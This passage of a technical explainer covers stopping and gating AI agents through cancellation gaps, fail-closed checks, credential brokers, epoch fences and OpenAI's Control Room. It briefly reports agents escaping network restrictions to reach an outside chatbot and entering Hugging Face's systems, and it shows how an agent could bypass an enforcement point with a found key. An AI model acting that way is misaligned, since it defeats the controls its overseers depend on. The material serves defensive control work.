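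Finally, the sources must supply accurate evidence. Santos-Grueiro used Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, to prove that every accepted justification contains a live approval for the current version. The proof assumes that no source reuses an identifier and that each approval stays attached to the version the manager approved. If the support system wrongly attached approval 3 to version 8, the mixed evidence from the earlier example would look like a single valid justification. His two-service prototypes don't fully meet these assumptions. In one, the version comes from what the agent observed, not from the approval record.

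A mistake in a tool's description can do as much damage as a deliberate lie. When Xu and colleagues labeled tools that make changes as "read-only", 97% of their 9,584 security cases ended in an unsafe action. Signatures couldn't help, because they show who wrote a description and that nobody has altered it, not whether it is true.

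## Stopping work that is already under way

When the refund agents misbehave, the person on call will probably press a stop button before working out which grant to withdraw. In many systems, that button ends the agent's process. The agent then can't start any new actions, but work it has already handed to other programs continues.

### One refund after the stop button

Suppose the agent puts an $80 refund in the job queue at 13:59:58, and an operator presses stop at 14:00:00.

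- **14:00:01:** The agent's process ends, and the control panel shows "stopped".
- **14:00:06:** The background program, which is a separate process, takes the refund from the queue. The enforcement point finds the grant still valid, because nobody has withdrawn it, and forwards the payment.
- **14:00:16:** The provider hasn't replied, so the background program schedules a second attempt for a minute later.
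- **14:01:16:** The second attempt goes out under the same identifier. The provider recognises it and replies that it has already paid.
- **14:01:18:** The provider sends the shop a callback, an automatic message reporting the payment. The callback starts a job that e-mails the customer and closes the complaint.

If the operator had also withdrawn the grant, the enforcement point would have blocked the payment at 14:00:06. A withdrawal at 14:00:07 would have been too late, because the request was already on its way.

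Other work can continue for longer. A helper agent runs in its own process, so it may keep working through cases it received before the stop. A nightly job that retries failed refunds may start hours later.

An agent's work can continue even after a controller gets a successful reply to its cancellation request, revokes the agent's token and sees the process exit. Zhu and Wang describe such a case, in which the agent has already placed a message in a remote queue and reserved an operation at a provider. A remote worker can then pick up the message and complete the operation.

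### Cancellation is a request

The Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* extension covers tool calls that take too long to answer at once. The server gives the client a task number for checking progress or requesting cancellation. Under the specification, the server must acknowledge a cancellation request but is "not obligated to actually stop the work". After the acknowledgement, the task may keep showing "working" and may end as "completed". The extension's overview lists the status "cancelled" with the remark "not always honored".

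A second standard, the A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, lets agents from different companies hand each other tasks and includes an operation called Cancel Task. Zhu and Wang describe it as an attempt to cancel that doesn't guarantee the underlying work has stopped. Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for Google's version of the operation, states: "If supported one should expect no more task updates for the task." A payment could still be going through after the updates stop.

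A protocol can't guarantee an immediate stop on many servers, because a remote job may have passed its commit point by the time the stop request arrives.

The Tasks specification also lets a client delete its records of a task as soon as it has requested cancellation. The shop's software should instead keep those records and continue checking until the task reaches a final status. It should then check the payment with the provider, because the status describes only the task.

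### What stop controls do in practice

Most developers build agents with a framework, a toolkit that runs the model, calls its tools and supplies controls for approval, cancellation and timeouts. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six frameworks: LangGraph, its JavaScript version LangGraph.js, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. All can pause for approval before an action except CrewAI, where human review comes only afterwards.

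Khan argues that these controls imply four promises. In Khan's tests, no framework kept every promise that applied to it. The tests used small programs without a language model. Each program wrote to a log when its action took effect, so the log showed when and how often the action happened.

| Implied promise | What went wrong | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing sensitive takes effect while a run waits for approval | an action running in parallel went ahead | all five frameworks with an approval gate |
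| A rejected action never happens | it happened before the person could answer | the same five |
| Resuming a run repeats nothing | an action from before the pause happened twice | LangGraph, LangGraph.js |
| Nothing takes effect after a cancellation | a tool finished its work afterwards | all six |
| Nothing takes effect after a timeout | a tool finished its work afterwards | LangGraph, LangGraph.js, Microsoft Agent Framework |

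The last two rows belong to one promise, that nothing more happens once the operator has seen the run stop.

In the parallel fault, the refund agent uses a single turn to request a $140 refund, which needs the manager's approval, and an e-mail telling the customer that the money is coming. The framework treats the two as independent branches. It pauses the refund and sends the e-mail, so the customer has the e-mail before the manager can reject the refund. In one of Khan's demonstrations, a web request reached its destination 512 milliseconds before a scripted rejection. A faster reviewer wouldn't have helped, because the framework completes the parallel action before it returns control to anyone who could reject it.

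Khan also generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph to find out which actions still go ahead during an approval pause. All 577 actions in the same step as the approval gate went ahead. None of the 363 actions that came after the gate on its own branch did, nor did any of the 331 parallel actions in later steps. One gate therefore does not pause the whole run, but a developer can protect a particular payment by placing it directly behind its own gate.

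Repeated actions have a different cause. When LangGraph resumes after an approval, it restarts the interrupted step from the beginning, as its documentation describes, so a payment made earlier in that step goes out again. LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK save completed work and did not repeat the payment.

Whether a tool can still act after a cancellation or timeout depends on how it runs. In Python, the frameworks Khan tested could lose control of a tool running on a separate thread, which executes alongside the main program. The run appeared cancelled to the caller, but the thread still finished the action. CrewAI reported a timeout only after the tool had finished, so the caller waited past the deadline and the action happened anyway. The OpenAI Agents SDK rejected timeouts on tools it couldn't interrupt. This is the best of the three behaviors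 because the developer learns of the problem while writing the program.

None of the frameworks formally guarantees these promises, and Khan leaves it to their maintainers to say whether a given gap is a bug or a design choice. But LangGraph's documentation describes its control as a way to "pause graph execution at specific points", and an operator could reasonably take that to mean the whole run pauses.

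### How often the parallel fault occurs

The parallel fault needs a model that requests two things at once. Khan ran four models on three tasks that tended to produce such requests, in a LangGraph program that had the approval pause on one branch and the sensitive action on another. The action took effect during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs:

- GPT-4o: 133 of 300
- Llama 3.3 70B: 56 of 300
- Claude Sonnet 4.6: 26 of 300
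- DeepSeek's chat model: 0 of 300

Whenever a model requested the action together with another call, the action went ahead. The earlier tests had made this nearly certain, as Khan acknowledges, so the figures mainly measure how often each model combines its requests on these tasks.

The combination is rarer in ordinary work. Khan examined 431 turns in which two models used tools on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The models tended to look things up in parallel and then make changes one at a time. None of the 71 turns that included an action needing approval also included a lookup. GPT-4o combined two changes in 9 of 52 such turns, and Claude never did. Khan therefore calls the fault latent, because the framework would let the second action through but the models seldom combine actions this way.

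The shop shouldn't rely on that habit. When Khan gave GPT-4o tasks with two independent actions, such as publishing a program and announcing it, the model requested both in one turn in all 500 runs. Khan chose those tasks for that purpose, but tasks with more than one action are common. The reference solutions for 60 of τ-bench's 165 retail and airline tasks contain at least two changes, and an agent that pays a refund would naturally tell the customer too.

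Public bug reports confirm some of the faults better than others. Khan found thirteen relevant incidents, of which six involved repeated work, two cancellation and five parallel approvals. The reports on parallel approvals describe frameworks mishandling several simultaneous pauses. Nobody reported that a parallel action had gone through while an operator was still deciding, although the operator might well not notice.

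### A gate outside the framework

Khan's repair, SoundGate, is a separate program that every action has to pass before it takes effect. Each request names the run it belongs to and carries a key for the action, such as "refund order 7731", which stays the same on every retry. The gate asks these questions in order:

1. Has somebody cancelled the run? If so, it refuses the action.
2. Has it already released an action with this key in this run? If so, it refuses the request as a duplicate.
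3. Has a person rejected the action? If so, it refuses.
4. Does the action need approval? If so, it holds the action until a person decides.
5. If none of these applies, it releases the action.

The framework can still run branches in parallel, restart steps and lose track of threads. But if a thread keeps running after a cancellation, the gate blocks any payment it attempts. Reads and calculations don't go through the gate, so the rest of the run continues while one payment waits.

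When Khan sent the actions from the same 1,200 runs through SoundGate, none took effect during the pause. The gate also repaired the other faults in every framework that had them. To check for side effects, Khan ran twenty τ-bench retail cases with automatic approval. The gate released all twenty legitimate changes and added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each, in cases that lasted about 37 seconds. Twenty changes are too few to rule out that the gate occasionally refuses a legitimate one, but the delay is negligible for a shop that pays six refunds a minute.

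Connecting a tool to the gate takes 22 lines of Python. Finding every tool that needs this code is harder, because a tool without it bypasses the gate. Khan's answer is to block the agent's network access to everything except the gate, so a forgotten tool fails with an error and somebody notices.

In the shop, the background program should request release from the gate just before it contacts the provider, because a release granted when the refund was queued would still be valid after a stop. Even then, the gate can't recall a payment it has already released. It also never releases the same key twice in a run, so the program can't simply retry a payment that fails after release, and someone has to find out from the provider what happened.

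### Confirming that everything has stopped

A gate can block later actions, but it doesn't show the operator whether anything is still pending elsewhere. By the time somebody presses stop, work may have spread to the shop's own queue, the payment provider and the courier company's agent. Zhu and Wang designed a protocol to determine whether a withdrawn grant can still cause an effect at any of them. It uses epochs, which are version numbers for authority, and fences, which are barriers at the receiving service that reject every request made under a retired epoch.

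1. **Retire the epoch.** The refund agents' grant is in epoch 7. The shop's central record moves it to epoch 8 in one step, after which nobody can issue or extend authority under epoch 7. The same step fixes the list of services to check and the list of messages already sent between them under epoch 7. Refunds that are already under way can still go through at this point.
2. **Fence each service.** The queue, the enforcement point in front of the payment provider and the courier's system each start refusing epoch 7. The news reaches them at different times, so a refund may go through in the meantime. Once its fence is up, the service has to issue a receipt showing that it had accepted the refund before then.
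3. **Settle what remains.** Each service lists the jobs, credentials, scheduled tasks and reservations that still depend on epoch 7. It closes each item, shows that it has expired, or moves it to another grant that is sufficient on its own.
4. **Account for every message.** Each message between services has a unique number. For every message sent, there has to be exactly one record of its fate: the recipient accepted it, a fence refused it, or it expired.
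5. **Give a verdict.** The protocol returns "quiescent" (stopped), "not quiescent" (not stopped) or "indeterminate" (cannot tell).

The fourth step matches individual message numbers, because separate checks of the queue and the enforcement point can miss a refund in transit. If the queue is checked just after it sends the refund, and the enforcement point just before the refund arrives, both will correctly show nothing pending. Comparing totals wouldn't be safe either, because one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out.

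For the shop, the verdicts might come out like this:

| Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|
| every service has a fence and nothing is pending, and a receipt shows that the only late refund was accepted before the fence went up | stopped |
| a refund under epoch 7 is waiting at a service without a fence | not stopped |
| the courier company doesn't answer | cannot tell |
| the courier company doesn't answer, and a refund under epoch 7 is waiting at a service without a fence | not stopped |

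A known problem outweighs missing evidence, and "cannot tell" doesn't become "stopped" just because time has passed. If the shop hears nothing, it can cancel the courier's access or call the company, but it can't treat the silence as confirmation that the courier has stopped.

"Stopped" means only that the withdrawn grant can cause no new effect at the listed services. Agents with other grants may still be working, and a refund sent before the fence remains paid.

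Zhu and Wang tested their software on 17 cases, and every result matched what they had specified in advance. The most useful comparison involved an action that a worker program had scheduled before anyone tried to stop it:

| What the controller did | Cases | Late action |
|---|---|---|
| requested cancellation and got an acknowledgement | 2 | accepted |
| also retired the epoch | 1 | accepted |
| also put up a fence | 2 | refused |

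The fence also worked after a restart and against a program that had loaded the old records before the epoch changed. A separately written checker agreed with all 17 results and rejected 44 records that the researchers had altered to look consistent.

This small test checked whether the software follows its own rules. The actions were entries in a local file, and no real payment provider or remote agent took part. The test does show that retiring an epoch isn't enough, because the central record prevents new grants but only the receiving service can reject work that already has one.

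### When a service offers no evidence

Some services don't list pending work, accept a fence, guarantee that old requests expire, or let anyone look up what happened. Zhu and Wang prove that no method can reliably certify such a service as stopped.

The argument compares a situation in which the courier's agent still has a collection to book for the shop with one in which it has none. The service sends the same replies in both, so any method that relies on those replies must give the same verdict in both. A verdict of "stopped" is wrong in the first situation, and with any other verdict the method fails to detect that the work has stopped in the second. Better software can't solve this because the missing information never reaches it, so the safe verdict is "cannot tell".

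The proof gives the shop a reason to ask about these features before connecting an agent to a new service. A provider's guarantee to drop unfinished requests after ten minutes would eventually settle the question if the provider's clock is reliable and the guarantee covers any jobs those requests started. If a provider has no fence, the shop can put its own in front, as long as every request passes through that fence. The fence wouldn't cover requests the provider had already received, so the shop would still need a way to look those up.

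The protocol depends on a complete list of services. If a developer connected the refund agent to a voucher system and forgot to list it, the protocol could return "stopped" while vouchers were still going out. A listed service that never recovers would prevent the protocol from ever returning "stopped".

### Work that is partly finished

A stop can also leave a job half done. Programmers often organise long jobs as sagas, in which each step has a matching action that compensates for it. If the job fails after the third step, the program runs the compensating actions for the completed steps, usually in reverse order. Cancelling a courier compensates for booking one, and charging a customer compensates for a mistaken refund.

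Compensation adds a new action and leaves the old one in place. For example, a courier may already have driven to a customer's house, and the customer may refuse the charge. Zhu and Wang therefore treat compensation as separate work that needs its own authorisation.

People planning a stop can easily overlook that repairs need separate authorisation. Once the fences are in place, they block all actions under epoch 7, including the stopped agent's attempts to clean up after itself. The shop needs a separate grant under the new epoch, limited to repairs and held by a person or program that had no part in the original problem.

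Compensation can also come too early. Suppose an $80 refund is still pending when the shop concludes that it succeeded and charges the customer $80 to reverse it. If the refund then fails, the customer has lost $80. The shop has to confirm the outcome of a step before compensating for it.

What to do next depends on where the stop falls in the job:

| Last thing that happened | State of the refund | What the shop should do |
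|---|---|---|
| the system reserved $80 of the budget | no money has left | return the $80 to the budget |
| the payment request went out, with no reply yet | unknown | ask the provider and keep the $80 reserved |
| the provider confirmed the payment | paid, but the complaint is still open | record the payment and close the complaint |
| the system recorded the payment and closed the complaint | finished | nothing |

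The shop can stop at the first or last row without leaving its records wrong or its payments uncertain. At the rows between them, finishing the paperwork is usually better than undoing the payment. Reversing a legitimate refund would create a second problem.

SoundGate doesn't find these points by itself. Khan notes that it doesn't protect an operation that takes several calls, so a cancellation can arrive between reserving a payment and completing it. The shop can reduce the danger by doing as much as possible before the money moves. For example, it can mark the order "refund in progress" first, so another agent doesn't pay again if the job stops halfway.

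A graceful stop, which lets each job reach its next safe point, suits routine maintenance. But if an attacker may be directing the agent, the agent could start another payment before reaching that point, so the shop should block payments at once and leave the half-finished cases to the person holding the repair grant. At six refunds a minute and a ten-second wait for the provider's reply, that person would probably have only one or two payments to trace.

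## Refusing when a check cannot be completed

A gate in front of the payment provider can block a refund only if it is running and gets a usable answer from the decision service. The service usually replies yes or no, but it can also reply too late, send an incomplete message, or have no rules to apply because someone deleted them. These cases are rare and hard to reproduce, so the code that handles them tends to get little testing.

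### Nine ways a check can go wrong

| What goes wrong | Example in the shop | Fail-closed response |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit denial | a $140 refund has no approval | refuse, and don't ask again unless something changes |
| Timeout | the decision service takes more than two seconds | hold the refund, repeat the check a few times, then pass the case to a person |
| Error | the service can't read the running total | hold the refund, as for a timeout |
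| Malformed answer | the reply breaks off halfway, or reads "ok" instead of "allow" | discard it and treat it as an error |
| Stale answer | a stored "allow" has expired or carries a retired epoch | discard it and ask again |
| Unknown action | the agent requests a gift voucher, which no rule mentions | refuse, and tell whoever maintains the rules |
| Missing policy | an update has deleted the refund rules | refuse every refund and raise an alarm |
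| Crashed enforcement point | the program between the queue and the provider has stopped | nothing gets through, because no other route exists |
| Unwritable audit log | the disk for payment records is full | refuse before any money moves |

Repeating a check is safe because a check moves no money. Repeating a payment is not, so the enforcement point has to keep the two apart. In outline, it could work like this:

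```
allowed = false
try:
    copy   = exact copy of the request
    answer = ask the decision service about copy (wait 2 seconds at most)
    if  answer.result  is exactly "allow"
    and answer.digest  equals the fingerprint of copy
    and answer.expires is later than now
    and answer.epoch   equals the current epoch:
        write copy and answer to the audit log
        allowed = true
on any error:
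    allowed = false

if allowed: send copy to the payment provider
else:       send nothing and report why
```

The program starts from "false", and only one path leads to "true". A timeout, a missing field or a full disk raises an error before the program reaches "true". A permit-biased version, which sends the money unless the result is "deny", would have released it on an empty or garbled reply.

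The payment comes after the error handling because a payment that times out may still have gone through. Reporting that payment as "refused" could lead to a second payment.

The program has to write the log entry before it makes the payment, because if it paid first and then found the disk full, it couldn't get the money back. The entry therefore records an attempt, and the program adds the result later.

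A program cannot handle its own crash, so that row of the table depends on how the shop connects its systems. If the queue can reach the provider only through the enforcement point, a crash there stops all payments. If the queue also has a direct backup connection, payments continue without any checks.

### How systems fail open by accident

A system can end up paying refunds blind through a small convenience that made sense when somebody added it. Here is one in Python:

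```
try:
    check_limits(refund)
except ServiceUnavailable:
    log("limit check unavailable")
pay(refund)
```

If the refund is over the limit, `check_limits` raises a different error and the program stops before the last line. If the decision service is down, the program catches the error, writes a warning and pays the refund. The developer may have wanted to stop outages from crashing the program. Ordinary tests won't expose the fault because they run while the decision service is up. The fix is to end the handler with an instruction to leave the refund unpaid.

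A default value can do the same damage in a single line:

```
allowed = settings.get("refunds_allowed", True)
```

The second value in the brackets applies when the setting doesn't exist. A developer adding a setting may choose `True` so that nothing breaks until everybody has filled it in. From then on, a deleted record or a misspelt name grants permission. Python also treats any non-empty text as true, so a program that tests `if answer:` will pay when the answer is the word "deny". The ScopeGate bug that let through "not a number" was similar, since that rule also allowed anything that didn't meet its test for refusal.

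Some checks cover only part of a large request. To keep delays short, a developer might have the checker examine at most fifty refunds in a batch. If the agent submits sixty, the last ten go through unexamined. An attacker who wants to exploit an outage usually has to wait for one, but anyone who can influence the agent may be able to choose the batch size. The checker should reject any batch it can't examine in full, and the agent can then submit smaller ones.

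A retry should never use a broader credential than the original request did. Suppose the shop's software has one provider key that works only for recent orders and another, meant for the accounts department, that works for everything. To reduce failed jobs, a developer makes the program try the second key whenever the first one fails. This helps if the first key has expired by mistake, but it also means that the program follows every refusal with another attempt that has more authority, so the narrow key no longer limits what the program can do.

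The agent may also have a second tool that doesn't go through the enforcement point. If "issue refund" goes through it but a general tool for running commands does not, an agent that finds the provider's key in a configuration file can use the general tool to pay a refund. Better error handling wouldn't prevent this, because the enforcement point never receives the request.

### A restrictive update that switched a feature on

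A check can also run as designed and produce the wrong result because the permissions it reads are wrong. OpenAI's *Codex, Connectors, Search, Agent, Deep Research, Custom GPTs, Project Sharing, ChatGPT Record* (2025), a write-up on the company's status page, describes such a fault. On 2 October 2025, a bulk update of stored permissions mistakenly gave ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu workspaces a highly restrictive role that overrode their existing permissions. Users lost access to features including the coding agent Codex, Agent Mode, Deep Research and connections to outside tools.

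In some workspaces, however, the update made ChatGPT Record, a feature for recording and summarising meetings, available even though those workspaces had disabled it. OpenAI doesn't explain how a restrictive role could do this. Perhaps the new role had no entry for Record and the feature was on by default, so the workspace's "off" setting no longer applied. If so, the fault resembles the default value of `True` above. Whatever the cause, replacing a whole set of permissions can remove prohibitions as well as grants, even when the replacement looks stricter.

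OpenAI noticed the problem after 41 minutes, through internal reports and error alerts. If the update had only switched things on, those alerts might well not have fired. Saltzer and Schroeder argue for denying access by default for the same reason, that mistakes which refuse access are easier to notice than mistakes which grant it.

The fix was a corrected configuration and a script that cleared stored permissions across all server clusters. According to the timeline, the fix was in place at 14:11, but full recovery took until 18:19 because old permissions remained in caches. The caches prolonged wrongful refusals in this case, but could have prolonged wrongful permissions in the same way.

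OpenAI said it would introduce such updates in several phases, make them easier to reverse, and add alerts for unusual changes in permissions. The shop could do the same on a small scale by applying new rules to one helper first and comparing its permissions before and after. Any new permission needs an explanation, even if the update was meant to remove permissions.

### Letting a broker hold the key

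Suppose the refund agent's software has the payment provider's key and instructions to check with the decision service before using it. The check then works only as long as the software follows those instructions. A bug or a forgotten branch of the program can skip the check, and a script that the agent writes can use the key directly.

A credential broker is a separate program that holds the key for the agent. The agent sends the broker a request without a key. The broker gets a decision and, if the answer is "allow", adds the key and forwards the request to the provider. The agent cannot pay without permission because it does not have the key.

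| What happens | Agent's software holds the key | Broker holds the key |
|---|---|---|
| the decision service is down | depends on the agent's software | the broker refuses |
| the agent's software skips the check | the payment goes out | the provider rejects a request without a key |
| the checking program crashes | the key still works | no payment can go out |
| an attacker copies everything the agent has | the attacker can pay from anywhere | the attacker can send requests only to the broker |
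| an attacker takes over the broker | doesn't apply | the attacker has the key |

Choi and colleagues' comparison of an advisory check with an enforced one illustrates the difference in the second row.

Some brokers give the agent a short-lived credential instead of forwarding its requests. This reduces the load on the broker, since the agent calls the provider directly. But payments no longer pass through the broker, so it can't apply the $100 limit or check whether somebody has withdrawn the grant. For refunds, where the provider may not enforce the shop's limits, the broker should forward every request.

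The old key may still be in a configuration file, a backup or a log that the agent can read, so the shop should have the provider cancel it and issue a new one for the broker alone. The broker must also keep the new key out of its replies and error messages.

The last row of the table shows the drawback of this design. A broker that serves many agents holds many keys, which makes it a valuable target. The shop can limit the damage from a break-in by running a separate broker for refunds, with a key that only allows refunds.

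### OpenAI's Control Room

OpenAI uses a similar arrangement to control its own research, except that the thing it withholds is the output of a model. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, introduces a central service that tracks the company's research jobs and can cut off their access to models. The jobs include training runs, evaluations and data processing. ETV Bharat's *Explained* (2026) follows a single job through the system:

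1. A researcher starts a program, which OpenAI calls the workload. The workload registers with Control Room and receives a job identifier. Registration links the job to an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is acceptably safe.
2. Whenever the workload needs output from a model, it sends a request with the job identifier to an inference engine, the software that runs the model.
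3. Before fulfilling the request, the engine asks Control Room whether the job may continue. If so, the model generates a response and the engine returns it.
4. If a person or a monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room marks the identifier as stopped.
5. The workload keeps running and can still ask for output. The engine checks the identifier, receives a denial and refuses.

Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* explains that a job may use several models on different engines, which may also serve other jobs. The stop is tied to the job's identifier, so it reaches every engine the job uses without halting other people's work.

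OpenAI put the check in the inference engines because it didn't want to rely on the workloads. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that the company considers research code too decentralised and changeable for critical protections, whereas all of it passes through a few fairly uniform inference engines. A workload with a serious bug can't generate output by itself, just as an agent without a key can't make a payment.

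A stop takes effect within 35 seconds. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the engines handle so many requests that they reuse stored permissions for a while, and that OpenAI says of the delay that it is "working to drive this number down to zero". For the refund agents, 35 seconds would mean up to four more payments, or $400. The 35-second limit holds only if answers already in progress also end within that time, and a check at the start of each request doesn't ensure this by itself.

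If a fault or an attack takes Control Room down, the engines refuse all requests until it returns. When OpenAI announced the system, this rule already applied to research on its most advanced models, and the company expected to extend it to the remaining research within days, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. If the engines also rely on stored permissions when an outage begins, they would start refusing requests only when those permissions expire.

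After a Control Room stop, the workload's own code keeps running, so a script that the model launched earlier could presumably finish. Control Room also can't recall anything a model has already sent, such as the requests OpenAI's agents used to get into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. It doesn't cover ChatGPT or the service that OpenAI sells to developers, where the company has other ways of taking models offline.

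A stopped job must also be unable to register again under a new identifier. Research programs often restart automatically after a failure, so if the job could re-register, the stop would last only until the next restart. The block should therefore extend to whatever approval the new registration relies on.

Running a model on an engine that never requests permission would open a bigger gap. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* also reports that OpenAI runs continuous automated checks for such engines. These checks serve the same purpose as cancelling old keys does for a broker. They can find a bypass only after somebody has created it, so their value depends on how quickly they find it.

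An agent keeps running until a person or an automated system orders it to stop. In September 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run used a gap in its network restrictions to reach an outside chatbot. CIOL reports that the monitoring system raised an alert about twelve minutes later and a person acknowledged it after another three. But the run continued for about two and a half hours after the alert, because staff were unsure whether the system should have stopped it automatically. If the alert had triggered an automatic stop with a 35-second delay, the run would have ended less than thirteen minutes after the agent's request, and removing the delay would have made almost no difference.

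CIOL notes that OpenAI has not published independent measurements of how Control Room performs under different conditions, or an independent assessment showing that every bypass has been closed. The company also hasn't disclosed how often it has used the system to end a job. The 35-second limit and the refusal during an outage are therefore OpenAI's own claims. Both seem technically plausible, and an outside tester could check them by switching the service off during harmless jobs and timing the last output from every engine.

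### Removing each dependency on purpose

In fault injection, engineers deliberately break one part of a system and observe what the rest does. For fail-closed design, the result that matters is how many actions the system still allows.

The shop needs a copy of its system with a stand-in for the payment provider that accepts requests and counts them without moving money. The count has to come from the stand-in, because an enforcement point that has failed may also report its own actions wrongly. The test then goes as follows:

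1. Send sixty valid refunds of $30 over ten minutes, twenty from each of the three agents, with everything working. All sixty should arrive. If they don't, a later count of zero may only mean that the test set-up is broken.
2. Restore the budget, remove one dependency and send another sixty.
3. Count what reaches the stand-in, and note when the last refund arrived and whether anybody received an alarm.
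4. Restore the dependency and watch the queue. Refunds that waited should go through a fresh check and keep to six a minute.
5. Repeat this for every row in the table of failures, and then for likely pairs, such as a slow decision service and a full disk.

An invented set of results shows how the counts can help locate a fault:

| What the tester did | Refunds that got through | Likely explanation |
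|---|---|---|
| switched off the decision service | 0 of 60 | the system refuses as intended |
| delayed its replies by ten seconds | 60 of 60 | the program pays after a timeout |
| deleted the refund rules | 60 of 60 | a missing rule counts as permission |
| filled the audit log's disk | 60 of 60 | the program pays before it writes the log |
| stopped the enforcement point | 20 of 60 | one agent still has its own copy of the key |

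The first two rows differ because a service that is switched off usually refuses the connection at once, while a slow one leaves the caller waiting. A program may handle these as separate errors, and its developer may have dealt with only one of them, so a tester who only switches services off will miss some faults. Sending a truncated reply, replaying yesterday's "allow" and setting a clock back by ten minutes each test a different part of the enforcement point's code.

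Valid refunds are best for most of these tests, since a forbidden one might be refused for some other reason. But the tester should add a few refunds above $100 and a few oversized batches, to find out whether a fault also removes the limits. It also helps to run the tests once against a version deliberately programmed to fail open, because if that version passes, the tests don't detect failing open.

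Faults that depend on timing need many more trials. If the tester cuts the connection at random moments during 300 payments and every payment that should be refused is refused, the true failure rate could still be about 1%. The rule of thumb is that with no failures in n independent trials, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is 3/n. To lower that limit to one in a thousand, the shop would need about 3,000 trials, which a program can run overnight against a stand-in.

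Fault injection doesn't show whether an operator can withdraw permission while everything is working. *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky's opinion column about network operators, proposes a drill for that. An employee gives an agent several harmless simulated changes, including a queued account update and a pending message to a supplier, and withdraws permission halfway through. Someone else then checks, without accepting a green light on a dashboard as proof, whether the queued work stopped, the credentials became invalid and any delegated tasks ended.

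The shop could combine the two by withdrawing the grant while the decision service is down. The enforcement point should refuse refunds during the outage and continue to refuse them after the service returns. If the service restarts from a backup made before the withdrawal, it may return "allow" again, with a fresh expiry time and an epoch number that matches its outdated records. The pseudocode above would catch this only if the enforcement point keeps its own record of the highest epoch it has seen and has already received the new one.

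## What refusing costs, and when to allow instead

If the enforcement point refuses whenever it can't complete a check, the shop can pay refunds only while every service behind that check is working. Suppose a payment needs four of them: the decision service, the database with the running total, the issuer of credentials and the audit log. If each works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently of one another, all four work at once for

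0.999⁴ ≈ 99.6%

of the time. A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so the shop would refuse refunds for about 173 of them. If a payment needed only one of these services, the figure would be 43.

Real services often share a network or a power supply, so their outages overlap, which shortens the shop's total downtime. If all four services always failed together, the total would be 43 minutes. The 173-minute figure is therefore close to the worst case.

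Longer tasks run into more checks. If a task has 50 steps and each step's check fails 0.1% of the time, the chance of at least one interruption is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

The independence assumption matters much more here. It fits stray faults such as lost messages, where repeating each failed check once would cut interruptions to about 0.005% of runs. But if the same 0.1% comes from a single 43-minute outage each month, the outage interrupts only the five-minute tasks that overlap it, about 0.11% of runs, and repeating the check a few seconds later rarely helps.

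*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026), which proposes controlling agents through a central service, states the drawback directly: "Fail-closed converts availability incidents into denials." It accepts this drawback because a control that fails open gives no protection when something goes wrong. But it adds that the service must then be as reliable as the most critical thing it governs. If the shop put its website's checkout behind the same decision service as its refunds, an outage that used to delay a few refunds would stop all sales.

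### The Google Cloud outage of June 2025

On 12 June 2025, a fault in a policy-checking component disrupted Google Cloud, Google Workspace and Google's security products around the world. Ventrata, whose checkout depended on Google Cloud, reproduces Google's full incident report on its status page, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

The component, Service Control, checks incoming requests against policies and usage quotas. Two weeks earlier, Google had added a new quota check to it, one region at a time. The new code couldn't handle blank fields, but the gradual release didn't reveal this because no existing policy triggered the code. Then somebody entered a policy change with blank fields, and Google's systems copied it to every region within seconds. Service Control crashed everywhere, restarted and crashed again.

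Google's engineers identified the cause within ten minutes and turned off the faulty check within forty, using a switch built for that purpose. Most regions then began to recover. The company's public status service was down too, so its first notice appeared about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers got no alarm from their own monitoring because it also ran on Google Cloud.

Requests failed because the program that had to pass them on kept crashing, not because anyone at Google had decided that they should fail whenever a quota was unreadable. Google promised to divide Service Control into isolated parts that fail open, so that it can still serve requests when one check breaks, and to distribute policy data gradually, with time to catch errors.

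Failing open makes sense for a check on a capacity quota. A customer who exceeds the quota for an hour uses some extra capacity, which is a small loss next to a worldwide outage. Google didn't specify which checks the change would cover, and failing open would be much riskier for a check on who may read a customer's files. It would also be risky for some quotas, such as the refund agent's $2,000 budget, because without that budget the shop loses its main protection.

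After two global outages of its network in late 2025, Cloudflare said in December that it was replacing "incorrectly applied hard-fail logic" in critical parts of its systems. In the finished design, which Cloudflare described in 2026, a component that can't read a new configuration keeps using the last one that worked. The company calls this "fail stale". If no old configuration is available, the component fails open or closed, depending on what its team chose beforehand. The bot-detection system involved in the November outage would fail open, so customers' traffic would keep flowing.

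The shop could treat its refund rules the same way, since yesterday's $100 limit is almost certainly still right today. But it shouldn't rely on a stored record that the manager's grant was valid yesterday, because she may have withdrawn it this morning.

### Weighing delay against harm

When a check fails, let p be the chance that the unchecked action is a bad one, H the harm it would do and D the cost of delaying it. Letting the action through costs p × H on average, and holding it costs D. Refusing is therefore cheaper when

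p > D / H

Suppose that holding a refund costs the shop $5 in complaints and staff time, and that paying a false claim costs $100. The shop should hold unchecked refunds if more than 5% of them would go to false claims. If a delay costs $500 and a bad action could cost $1,000,000, the threshold drops to 0.05%, or one in 2,000.

Delaying a false claim does the shop no harm, so strictly, the calculation should count only delays to honest customers. That changes the threshold to D / (D + H), or about 4.8% in the refund example. This correction is usually smaller than the uncertainty in the other figures.

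Delay also costs more as an outage goes on. A customer may not notice a ten-minute wait but will probably complain about a weekend, so the shop can start by refusing and reconsider after a few hours. The choice also depends on the size of the refund. If 8% of claims are false and a delay costs $5, paying without checking makes sense only for refunds below $62.50 ($5 / 0.08).

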